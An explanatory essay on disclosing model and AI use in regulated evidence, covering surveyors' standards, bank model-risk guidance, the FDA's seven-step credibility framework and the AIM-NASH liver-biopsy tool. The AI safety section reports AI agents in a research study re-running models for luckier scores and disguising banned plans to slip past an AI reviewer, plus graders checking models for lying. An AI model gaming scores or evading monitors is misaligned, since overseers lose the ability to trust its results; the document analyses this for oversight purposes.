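# Disclosing the use of AI and models in regulated evidence, and what would carry over to AI safety claims

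## What a disclosure of model use has to tell the reader

Drug regulators, bank supervisors, journal editors and judges regularly receive conclusions that someone reached with the help of a model. A disclosure duty is a rule or expectation that whoever offers such a conclusion tell the people judging it that they used a model or an AI system, and how. The duties differ a good deal between fields, but they all address the same problem, which is that the reader can see the result but usually cannot see the work behind it. AI developers now face the same problem because they use AI systems to produce part of the evidence that other AI systems are safe.

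A model is a method that uses assumptions to turn input data into estimates, predictions or classifications. Examples include a pricing formula, a simulation of how a drug leaves the blood, and an AI system that sorts X-rays. Some regulators define the term more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* limits it to complex quantitative methods built on statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The broader definition, which treats AI systems as one kind of model among several, is more useful for comparing fields.

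A mortgage lender asks a surveyor what a house is worth, and the surveyor's software estimates £400,000 from the floor area, the age of the building and the prices of forty recent sales nearby. The estimate rests on the assumption that those forty houses resemble this one in whatever matters to buyers. If thirty of them sold before the town's largest employer closed, the assumption fails, but the lender can't tell this from the figure alone.

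The lender can do little about this from outside, because the surveyor holds the list of sales and the software company holds the code. Even the company's customers may not see the code. The Federal Reserve warns banks that a vendor may not give them the code, data or methodology they would have if they had built the model themselves. The surveyor may also have run the software three times with different selections of comparable sales, got £360,000, £375,000 and £400,000, and reported only the highest. The arithmetic would be sound each time, but a lender who sees one number cannot tell that the choice of sales moved the answer by £40,000, and has no particular reason to ask.

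### Use, role and grounds

A disclosure can reveal that a model contributed (use), how much the conclusion depends on the model (role), and the reasons for trusting its output on the question at hand (grounds).

A little algebra shows why a reader needs more than the bare fact. Suppose the surveyor forms her own estimate, *s*, and blends it with the software's figure, *m*, giving the software a weight *w* between zero and one:

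valuation = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

If the surveyor's own estimate is right and the software is wrong by an amount *e*, the valuation is wrong by *w* × *e*, where *w* is the weight she gives the software. With an error of £30,000 and a weight of one third, the lender's figure is £10,000 out. If she simply signs what the software produced, the weight is one and the figure is out by the full £30,000. If the report states only that the firm used valuation software, the lender knows only that *w* is above zero. The lender can learn *w* from an account of the software's role, and can judge the likely size of *e* from the grounds for relying on it, for instance that it came within 5% of the sale price for nine in ten houses sold in the same town last year. The lender needs both to work out how wrong the valuation might be.

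In practice, surveyors seldom write down how much weight they gave the software's figure, and a stated weight might well be too low. If a surveyor reads that figure, *m*, before visiting the house, her own estimate, *s*, may drift towards it, so that *s* already contains some of *m*. An honest account of the model's role therefore has to include the order in which people did the work as well as how they divided it.

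Surveyors work under a duty of this kind. Their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), brought a standard on AI into effect on 9 March 2026. According to Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, a surveyor whose AI system has a material impact on the service must tell the client in writing and in advance when AI will be used and for what purpose. The contract must also name the parts of the process that involve AI. The client therefore learns that AI is used without having to ask, and learns part of the role it plays.

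Clients mostly have to ask for the grounds for relying on a system's output. On request, they can get written information on the system's limitations, the checks the firm made before using it, and the firm's decisions about whether the output was reliable. The firm should already have those decisions on file, since a named surveyor has to take responsibility for a written record of the assumptions, the concerns and the conclusion. (Where software produces results in bulk, the firm checks random samples instead.) If the surveyor concludes that nobody could reasonably use the output for its purpose, the firm has to tell the client without being asked. This spares most clients documents they would never read, but a client has to know enough to ask for the most important information.

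### Who checks, and with what force

Grounds usually come from validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended for its purpose and finding its limits. For the valuation software, a firm could question the assumptions, compare past valuations with the prices the houses later sold for, and repeat the comparison when the market changes direction. The purpose matters because good results on suburban semis are very little evidence that the software can value a converted chapel. The Federal Reserve similarly tells banks that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk when somebody misapplies it.

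Validation is easiest when the true outcome can be observed later, as a sale price can. It is much harder for rare disasters, because confirming a prediction would require a disaster to happen, and a record without failures is only limited evidence of safety. For example, 1,000 independent trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000.

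Whether anyone has to do this work depends on the legal force of the text that calls for it. Guidance sets out what a regulator expects but is not itself legally binding, whereas breaking a binding rule can be penalised in itself. The agencies behind the American bank guidance state that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism, though they may still act against violations of law or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The surveyors' standard is not law either, but RICS members must comply with it. Pullinger and Rowlands use "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for best practice, to which there may be acceptable alternatives. RICS takes the standard into account in disciplinary proceedings and thinks judges are likely to consider it too. Anyone who reads a "should" in such a document therefore needs to find out what happens to people who ignore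 it before treating it as only advice.

Who receives a disclosure also matters. A regulator who receives it in confidence can see trade secrets and ask for more, but outsiders have to take the regulator's word. An examiner on site can open files that the firm did not choose to send and question the staff who built the model. In a lawsuit, the opposing party has a strong incentive to look for mistakes and can hire an expert to find them, but only some disputes become lawsuits. More people can read a public disclosure, but they have the least power to compel an answer, and the readers include competitors and people who would misuse the details.

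Some AI developers invite an outside tester, an arrangement that fits none of these neatly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It worked under an unpaid agreement and had access for ten business days. METR drafted a summary of the work, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The testers wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's own AI research. They were not trying to verify that the company had kept to any threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). METR states all of this near the top of the summary, and a reader who skipped those lines could easily mistake the test for a general safety inspection.

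### AI safety claims, and the AI behind them

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement that its AI system lacks a dangerous ability or tendency, or that its safeguards suffice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, has examples of each. On ability, Anthropic judges that the model does not reach CB-2, its threshold for capabilities relating to novel chemical or biological weapons. On tendency, it puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". On safeguards, it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its restrictions). This last claim is of a weaker kind than the other two because it reports the result of a search, so its value depends on how hard people searched.

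The estimate of "low" is a judgement and can change. On its Transparency Hub, a site of shorter summaries for the general reader, Anthropic (2026) explains that it raised the estimate to "low" from "very low" in August because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the long argument for the estimate into eight numbered claims, two of which have subclaims. One of the claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment.

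In a system card from May 2026, Anthropic lists an automated behavioural audit among the primary evidence for its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the audit as the most comprehensive alignment test the company runs. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit of Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios. In testing of this kind on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and then had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying to the user or claiming to have finished a task that was not done. The reviewing model is an AI grader, meaning an AI system that reads another system's outputs and judges whether they show a given behaviour.

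The use of a model is easy to see. Its role is harder to find, because a reader has to trace the audit through the alignment assessment and the numbered claims to the conclusion of "low". The grounds for relying on it would include how often the grader is wrong. If the grader caught only half of the sessions in which a model lied, and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 2%. Anthropic advises readers to use these scores mainly to compare models, for the separate reason that the grader scores every behaviour even in sessions where it is unlikely to come up. Comparisons can still hold if the grader misses the same share of lies in every model, but the missed lies would still affect a statement about the absolute level of risk.

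*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique of the card for an earlier model, also objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption. The critique concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that the model is unsafe, and that seems proportionate. The objection applies to the argument in the *Risk Report* as well as to the tests, since the report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

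AI can do most of the research on fixing alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to counter ten such failures in small open models. The main results do not concern a commercial product, but a developer could base a safety claim on the same kind of evidence.

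An agent in their system surveys the literature, picks a method and describes it in a short paper, which the system freezes before there are any results. One AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test material, and another compares the code with the paper. The system then uses the method to train the small model, and a separate evaluator scores the model, using fixed rules on some benchmarks and an AI judge on others. A third monitor then scans the record of every attempt for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reads each suspicious record in full. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In an early trial closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 assembled training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the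 version Anthropic released.

The statement "we used AI" would be true of this study but would leave out nearly everything. Chen and colleagues disclose far more, including details that outsiders rarely see. They count 1,601 methods across all runs, and they warn that the agents' figure in their comparison with human researchers is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The bias can be large. If 150 equally good methods were scored with independent, normally distributed noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the method's true value by luck alone.

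The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them the agent had re-run an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because it covers only what AI monitors noticed, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. They also describe their benchmarks and audits as proxies for how a model would misbehave in actual use, so even a run without cheating would not measure that misbehavior directly.

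Four fields already have rules or expectations for this general kind of evidence. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks drug companies what question a model is used to answer, how much the answer depends on the model, and why its output is credible for that use. Bank supervisors ask whether a bank has validated its models and let independent experts challenge them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the supervisors' best-known letter on the subject in April. Journal editors ask authors whether they used AI and for which parts of the work. Courts ask whether a method is reliable enough for its results to count as evidence, and some judges also ask lawyers whether they used AI to help write their filings.

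## Submitting AI-produced evidence to the FDA

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to satisfy the FDA that the drug is safe, effective and consistently made, and AI models now produce some of the evidence. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, recommends seven steps for showing that a model's output deserves trust for one particular use. The FDA calls this trust credibility. The guidance was still a draft in late October 2026. Like other guidance, it is not binding, so a sponsor (the company or person responsible for a trial or an application) may take another approach that satisfies the law.

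The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) received over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. A 2026 paper, *Methodological and regulatory considerations for causal AI in drug development*, gives a later count of more than 800 since 2016. Both figures count submissions, and one drug can generate many submissions over its development. They don't show how much each submission depended on the AI, or how much the sponsors disclosed about it.

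### Which uses of AI count

The guidance applies when a sponsor uses a model to produce information or data that supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA's examples include predicting how the body handles a drug, turning large sets of patient data into trial outcomes, processing reports of side effects and choosing manufacturing conditions. The agency also counts some of a company's own actions as regulatory decisions, such as the checks that manufacturing rules require. The guidance can therefore cover an AI system on a production line even if the company never sends the system's output to the agency.

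The FDA leaves out drug discovery, presumably because a promising molecule has to go through the same laboratory and clinical tests however somebody found it. It also leaves out AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, for instance by managing internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission. This second exclusion applies only if the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A language model that tidies the prose of a trial report meets that condition. If the same model reads patients' notes and decides which events to record as side effects, it is helping to produce the results and is in scope, even if the company calls it a writing tool.

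The sponsor makes this decision first, so the FDA may never learn about an AI system that the sponsor has classed as a writing aid. The agency encourages sponsors who are uncertain to contact it early, but a sponsor who is wrongly confident in its classification has no reason to do so.

A use outside the guidance is still subject to the law. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that the FDA treated the company's failure to review those documents as a violation of an existing manufacturing rule. The FDA added that an authorized person in the company's quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces or recommends. When investigators found gaps in the company's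 process validation, its representatives allegedly blamed the AI for not flagging the requirement, according to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*. The guidance's exclusion probably would not have covered this use, even if the company thought of its AI as a drafting aid, because specifications and production records affect drug quality. The rule on human review applies whether or not a company discloses its use of AI.

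### Steps 1 to 3: the question, the context of use and the risk

In step 1, the sponsor writes down the question of interest, meaning the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. The FDA gives two invented examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk, and the sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify such participants. The question is which participants are at low enough risk to do without inpatient monitoring. Drug B is an injectable medicine in multidose vials, and its manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. The question is "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?"

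Neither question mentions AI. The FDA wants sponsors to judge how serious a wrong answer would be from the question, regardless of how they use the model, so the wording at step 1 affects the grade at step 3. If Drug A's sponsor asked only which participants the nurses should visit first, while everyone stayed in hospital, a wrong answer would do much less harm, but the trial would no longer spare any participants a night in hospital.

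In step 2 the sponsor describes the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering the question. The description covers what the model will predict, how people will use the output, and whether they will also consider other evidence. Drug A's model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab results, then sorts participants into low- and high-risk groups. This sorting alone determines who stays in. Drug B's model checks for deviations in volume, but the manufacturer also measures the fill of a representative sample from each batch before release, so the release decision does not depend on the model alone. The sponsor has a good deal of freedom at this step because it can give the model a smaller role.

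In step 3 the sponsor grades the model risk, which the FDA defines as the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. The grade applies to a particular use of the model, so the same software can be high risk in one trial and low risk in another. It combines model influence and decision consequence, which are rated separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence on the same question, which is close to the weight *w* that the surveyor gave her software. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong answer would be. The FDA recommends that sponsors consider both the severity and probability of the harm.

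| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's job | Decide who goes home after a dose | Check the fill level of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Independent measurement of a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because a participant could have a life-threatening reaction away from proper treatment | High, because a badly filled vial could lead to medication errors |
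| Model risk | High | Medium |

Other evidence can lower a grade, as it does for Drug B. Without the batch samples, the AI would be the only check on volume, and its influence would be high, as it is for Drug A. The samples reduce its influence to low and the overall grade from high to medium. The consequence doesn't change, because a badly filled vial is just as dangerous however the factory checks it. Drug A's sponsor could do something similar by having a doctor assess every participant and sending home only those whom both the doctor and the model rate as low risk. The doctor would have to make her assessment before seeing the model's answer, as with the surveyor's own estimate.

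The "low" rating for the AI's influence in the Drug B example seems too low for some faults, though. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials, 50 of them underfilled at random, and the manufacturer measures 50. The chance that the sample contains no underfilled vial is about 78%, so the AI is almost the only check for scattered faults. If one vial in five were underfilled, the sample would almost certainly reveal it. The FDA gives no sample size for Drug B, and a sponsor who copies the example should work out which errors its second source of evidence could catch.

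The FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk from V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for assessing computer models of medical devices. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, or ACRO (2025), whose members run trials for drug companies, asks the agency to cite a 2020 paper as a link between the standard and the FDA's approach to AI. In that paper, Kuemmel and colleagues considered a credibility framework for simulations of how a drug moves through the body.

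ASME wrote V&V 40 for physics-based models, and the FDA credits it only for steps 1 to 3. An engineer who simulates the stress on an implant can check whether the equations suit the material. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, which is presumably why so much of step 4 concerns data.

### Step 4: the credibility assessment plan

In step 4 the sponsor writes a credibility assessment plan for establishing that the model is good enough for its context of use. The effort should match the grade from step 3. The FDA may request minimal information for certain low-risk models, and everything on its list and more for high-risk models. Performance criteria should also be stricter for high-risk models, but the FDA sets no pass mark. The sponsor includes whichever of the following apply.

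| Part of the plan | What the sponsor describes |
|---|---|
| Model | Inputs and outputs, architecture (such as a convolutional neural network), features and how the sponsor selected them, parameters, and the reason for choosing this approach |
| Development data | The source of the training and tuning data, how the sponsor split, processed and labelled them, and why they are relevant and reliable for this use |
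| Training | Learning method and settings, measures against overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that do not hold elsewhere), and any pre-trained model with the data behind it |
| Test data | How the sponsor kept them independent of the development data, the justification for any overlap, and how well they match the conditions of use |
| Performance | Agreement between predictions and observed data, and metrics such as sensitivity and specificity, all with confidence intervals |
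| People | Performance of the human and the AI together, if the context of use has a person in the loop |
| Limitations | Weaknesses of the approach, including potential biases |
| Software | Quality checks on the code, how the sponsor resolved errors, and how it tracked version changes |

The model learns from training data, and tuning data help the sponsor choose between a small number of trained versions. Machine-learning engineers often call the tuning data a validation set, but the FDA does not use "validation" in that sense. The sponsor uses test data last, and must not have used them to train the model. Independent test data can come from a different clinical trial or health care system, or, in manufacturing, from different batches. They can still differ from the data the model will be used on, so independence alone is not enough. A model for Drug A that performed well on healthy volunteers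 in their thirties might do badly on elderly patients with kidney disease.

Drug A also shows why the FDA wants confidence intervals. Suppose 20 people in the test data had the reaction, and the model rated 18 of them high risk. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, would be 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The model might miss anywhere from one in a hundred to nearly a third of the people who will have the reaction. With 200 cases and the same 90% sensitivity, the interval narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. A sponsor who reported only the 90% would hide this difference, which could decide whether any patients are allowed to go home.

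The item on people matters whenever a sponsor relies on human oversight to catch errors. If a doctor can overrule Drug A's model, the relevant figure is how many reactions the doctor and the model miss when working together. A doctor who accepts nearly everything the model suggests adds little safety, and testing the model alone could not reveal this.

The FDA asks which activities used each dataset, but not how many candidate models the sponsor tried. In the worst case, where a sponsor used its test data to choose among those models, it would therefore have to explain the overlap. The number tried is still easy to report and useful to a reader, as it was in Chen and colleagues' study.

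### Steps 5 to 7: results, report and verdict

Step 5 is to carry out the plan. The sponsor's main choice is whether to talk to the FDA first, which the agency strongly encourages. The FDA offers formal meetings and separate programmes for subjects such as trial design and manufacturing. At a minimum, the sponsor brings its answers to steps 1 to 3 and the checks it proposes, and can fill in the detail after hearing the agency's comments. A sponsor that doesn't consult the FDA first may learn only after finishing the work that the agency would have graded the risk higher.

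Nobody has to submit the plan to the FDA before there are results. But a sponsor that shows the FDA a detailed plan early gets much the same protection as the frozen papers gave in Chen and colleagues' study. If somebody later suspects the sponsor of changing its criteria after seeing the results, it can point to the record.

In step 6, the sponsor writes a credibility assessment report with the results and any deviations from the plan. If the sponsor planned to test Drug A's model on participants from three hospitals but got data from only two, the report should describe the change. A reader can then ask whether patients at the third hospital were sicker.

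The sponsor can submit the report to the FDA as a self-contained document in a regulatory submission or meeting package, or hold it and make it available on request, for example during an inspection. The FDA expects sponsors to settle with it, during early consultation, whether, when and where to submit the report. After a drug goes on sale, companies generally keep their safety monitoring processes and procedures on file without submitting them. A manufacturer's detailed plans for maintaining a production model likewise normally stay in the factory's quality system, and the manufacturer puts a summary in the marketing application if the model is specific to a product or process.

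These examples still leave many sponsors unsure whether the FDA will expect to review a given model's documentation, which is the first thing a compliance officer wants to know. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) points out that the draft does not directly address this. It is sensible to write the report as though an inspector will read it, because a sponsor that assembles it only on request will be reconstructing decisions from memory.

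In step 7 the sponsor and the FDA consider whether the model is adequate for its context of use. Either of them can conclude that it isn't, given the level of risk. The FDA lists five possible outcomes in that case. Its two worked examples stop at step 3, but it is fairly easy to see what each outcome could mean for Drug A:

- The sponsor adds other kinds of evidence so that the model has less influence, such as a doctor's separate assessment.
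- It makes the credibility checks more rigorous or adds development data, ideally from more people who had the reaction.
- It introduces controls to reduce the risk, perhaps by sending participants home with a monitoring device and a nurse on call.
- It changes the modelling approach.
- It accepts that the output is not credible enough for this context of use, and rejects or revises the context. Everyone might stay in hospital again, with the model only advising nurses on whom to check first.

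Although adding evidence or controls doesn't change the model, it is often the quickest way to protect patients, especially when collecting better data would take another trial.

A model that passes its credibility checks may not stay adequate. Its performance can change when new inputs differ from its training data, which the FDA calls data drift, and some models also change as they run. Sponsors should monitor performance for as long as they use a model, and repeat some of the checks after a significant change. If a change affects performance, the manufacturer may have to report it to the FDA under existing rules. The manufacturer can also agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make without a prior submission.

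### Objections in the public comments

*Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft guidance. Commenters broadly supported grading models by risk but thought that key elements were too vague to work with (*Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development*, The Pharma Letter, 2025). The agency has not issued a revised text, so the best available replies to these comments come from the draft itself and the agency's actions since.

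Many commenters wanted more examples. ACRO asks for anonymized cases from real submissions, successful and unsuccessful, including some in which a human checked the AI's output. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, or CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines, asks for a decision tree with low-, medium- and high-risk uses. The draft has no low-risk example. The FDA explains that the draft's examples stop at step 3 because the right checks depend on details of each development programme that an invented case cannot capture. This is a fair reason not to prescribe a template but a poor one for withholding real cases, which include those details. The agency has hundreds of submissions to draw on.

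The biotechnology trade group BIO wants the FDA to state that models with little or no risk need neither a plan nor a report. PhRMA, which lobbies for large drug companies, wants the agency to state that models with no effect on patient safety, drug quality or study reliability are outside its authority. Both requests would save work on trivial uses, but the sponsor is the first to grade a model's risk, and a complete exemption would remove the record others need to check that grade. A one-page record of steps 1 to 3 would take little work and avoid this problem. The April 2026 warning letter also suggests why the FDA would hesitate to give up authority over a whole category of uses.

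Sponsors that buy their AI from a vendor often cannot see how the vendor trained or maintains the model. BIO asks for a way to get this information to the FDA while protecting the vendor's secrets, and CHPA asks what counts as sufficient disclosure for a commercial product. The draft gives no specific answer, but vendors might be able to use a drug master file, which lets a supplier send confidential information directly to the FDA so that a sponsor can refer to it without reading it. The FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) includes a planned guidance on using these files for models. It appears under generic drugs and the title does not mention AI, so vendors cannot count on it yet.

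Commenters also disagree with parts of the draft or worry about how reviewers will interpret them. ACRO wants the final text to confirm that transparency means disclosing data, methods and the relation between inputs and outputs, and does not require a model whose reasoning people can follow. The draft seems compatible with this, because the FDA asks how the sponsor built the model and how well it performed on independent data, but does not ask for an explanation of each prediction. For Drug A, a good record on 200 true cases would be better evidence than a plausible explanation of why the model sent one participant home. An explanation could still help a doctor notice that the model had relied on a mistyped lab result, so sponsors should probably offer one where they can.

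Risk is harder to assess when one model's output becomes another's input. ACRO points out that the draft does not specify whether to assess each model, the chain, or both. Suppose a first model extracts lab values from patients' records and is right 95% of the time, and a second model is right 95% of the time when those values are correct. If any extraction mistake spoils the result, the chain is right only about 90% of the time. ACRO wants sponsors to choose a method and give their reasons. The FDA's definitions suggest grading the whole chain, because consequence and influence both depend on the question, and the whole chain answers it. The sponsor would still need to describe each model in the plan to find out where an error began.

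The Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that works on drug development methods, asks how the FDA would evaluate generative AI. Steps 1 to 3 can apply to any model. The metrics in step 4, such as sensitivity and specificity, mainly suit models that sort cases or make numerical predictions. A sponsor whose model writes free text would first have to decide what counts as an error, then have someone mark a sample of the output for errors. The FDA does not claim that its list of metrics is exhaustive, so a sponsor can propose such measures, but it would have little help in doing so.

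The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy points out that the examples concern harm to patients rather than harm to the information behind a regulatory decision. An AI system that misreads scans in a trial might injure no participants but still make an ineffective drug look useful, and later patients would then take it instead of a treatment that works. The FDA's definition of decision consequence is broad enough to include this, but a sponsor who learned the method from Drugs A and B could easily overlook it. Duke-Margolis also wants clearer rules on what a drug's label should disclose about AI in the clinical studies. A credibility report may go to the FDA or stay in the company's files, but either way it doesn't inform the doctor who prescribes the drug.

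CHPA asks which changes to a model during maintenance are large enough to require new checks. The FDA currently says this depends on the model's risk and on how much its performance changed, and has sponsors propose their own triggers for retesting. A universal threshold would be hard to defend, since a one-point fall in accuracy might be trivial in one use and dangerous in another. A reasonable compromise would be to require sponsors to set their threshold before they see the new results.

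### Status and what CDER plans next

CDER's page on AI in drug development still describes the text as a draft, and the FDA's list of drug guidances issued between 12 January and 20 October 2026 does not include a final version. The list does include M15, a final guidance dated 3 June on the general principles of model-informed drug development. M15 is an international guidance about models in general, and *Mechanistic Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Drug Therapy* cautions against presenting it as a guideline on AI.

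CDER's 2026 agenda adds two related subjects. The February edition lists "AI and ML Quality Considerations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing" (ML is machine learning). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the July update adds supplemental guidance on computer software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. The FDA had issued neither by 20 October, and it is not bound to issue anything on the agenda. The agenda covers new and revised drafts, so the absence of the January 2025 guidance is no evidence that the FDA has abandoned plans to finalize it.

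Staff changes make the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left by late July. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, the CDER contact named on the draft, said it was unclear who was leading the agency-wide work.

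*The future of AI regulation in drug development* reports that some critics object to regulating through non-binding documents because they think it reduces accountability and certainty. But it also lets the FDA adapt to individual cases, which is a real advantage when models are changing so quickly. For now, a sponsor can use the seven steps as the best published account of what the agency wants to know, provided it confirms the details with the review team. Anyone looking for a final version may also need to search for "super intelligence", which the FDA (2026) has begun to write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

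## What other health bodies ask, and an AI tool that was accepted

AIM-NASH is a real case, unlike the FDA's invented Drugs A and B. This AI tool scores liver biopsies and has completed review in both Europe and the United States. PathAI, a Boston company, built it for trials of drugs against MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis, formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a favourable opinion in February 2025, and the FDA followed in December.

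Both agencies gave the tool a "qualification", meaning they accept it for a stated purpose without tying it to one drug. Any company developing a MASH treatment can now use the tool to support its application, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*. The European Medicines Agency's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)* describes this as the agency's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. It was also the FDA's first qualification of an AI tool (FDA, 2025).

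### What the pathologist decides

In a MASH trial, pathologists score four features of each biopsy: fat (steatosis, 0 to 3), lobular inflammation (0 to 3), swollen liver cells (ballooning, 0 to 2) and scarring (fibrosis, 0 to 4). The first three add up to an activity score. Trials commonly admit patients with an activity score of at least 4 and at least one point for each of its three features, and later use the same scales to judge whether the drug worked. Expert pathologists often disagree about the scores, so trials may use a panel.

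The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the tool as "an aid to a single central pathologist" for enrolling patients and evaluating outcomes in phase 2 and phase 3 trials. PathAI had proposed calling it "an adjunctive tool", but the agreed context of use is more specific. The pathologist has to confirm that the sample is usable, look for other disease, and accept or reject each of the four scores. The laboratory has to scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner.

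The pathologist has less control than this suggests. If her score is within one point of the tool's, she accepts the tool's score. If the scores differ by two points, she rejects the tool's score and a second pathologist reviews the slide. When the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final. PathAI designed the two-point rule to keep individual habits out of the scores, which is a sensible aim when pathologists disagree so much. But a one-stage improvement in fibrosis can count as success in a MASH trial, so the pathologist has to accept a disagreement as large as the effect being measured.

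In the main validation study, the pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. The FDA describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation", which is true of their formal duty, but the two-point rule and the rejection rate would better show how much a trial's result depended on the AI.

### How PathAI tested it

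PathAI trained the tool on more than 6,000 images of each of two stains, with 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. Ten pathologists supplied scores for the part of the system that turns marked features into a grade. PathAI then tested the tool on slides from trials it had not used in training, and locked the model before the main validation.

The EMA's executive summary describes the acceptance criteria for the first of these trials as predefined. According to the detailed account, PathAI had not documented the criteria before that test, although it did so before the next one. This was a small lapse in a large programme, but someone reading only the summary would miss it.

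Most of the validation relies on a statistic called weighted kappa, which measures how well two sets of scores agree:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

PathAI used linear weights, so a two-point difference between scores counts twice as much as a one-point difference. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.65 means the weighted disagreement is 35% of what would be expected by chance.

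The clinical validation tested the whole workflow on 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Panels of two expert pathologists, with a third to break ties, set the reference score for each case. Eight other pathologists scored slides by hand, with at least three readings per case, and six scored them with the tool's help. PathAI had to show that using the tool lowered agreement with the panel by no more than 0.1, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. It also calculated how well the tool would have done without a pathologist.

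| Feature | Pathologist with the tool | Pathologists alone | Difference (95% interval) | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

The tool passed on all four features. It did clearly better on the two that pathologists find hardest, but made almost no difference to fat and fibrosis. The pathologist's review raised agreement by at most 0.017 (last column). The review may still help catch a bad slide or a different disease, but there is little sign that it corrects the scores.

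The EMA asked what would happen if the missing scores had been unfavourable to the tool. PathAI replaced them with the worst plausible values for the tool and the best for the manual readers, and the tool still met the 0.1 margin in the clinical validation. Other fields could easily copy this demanding check.

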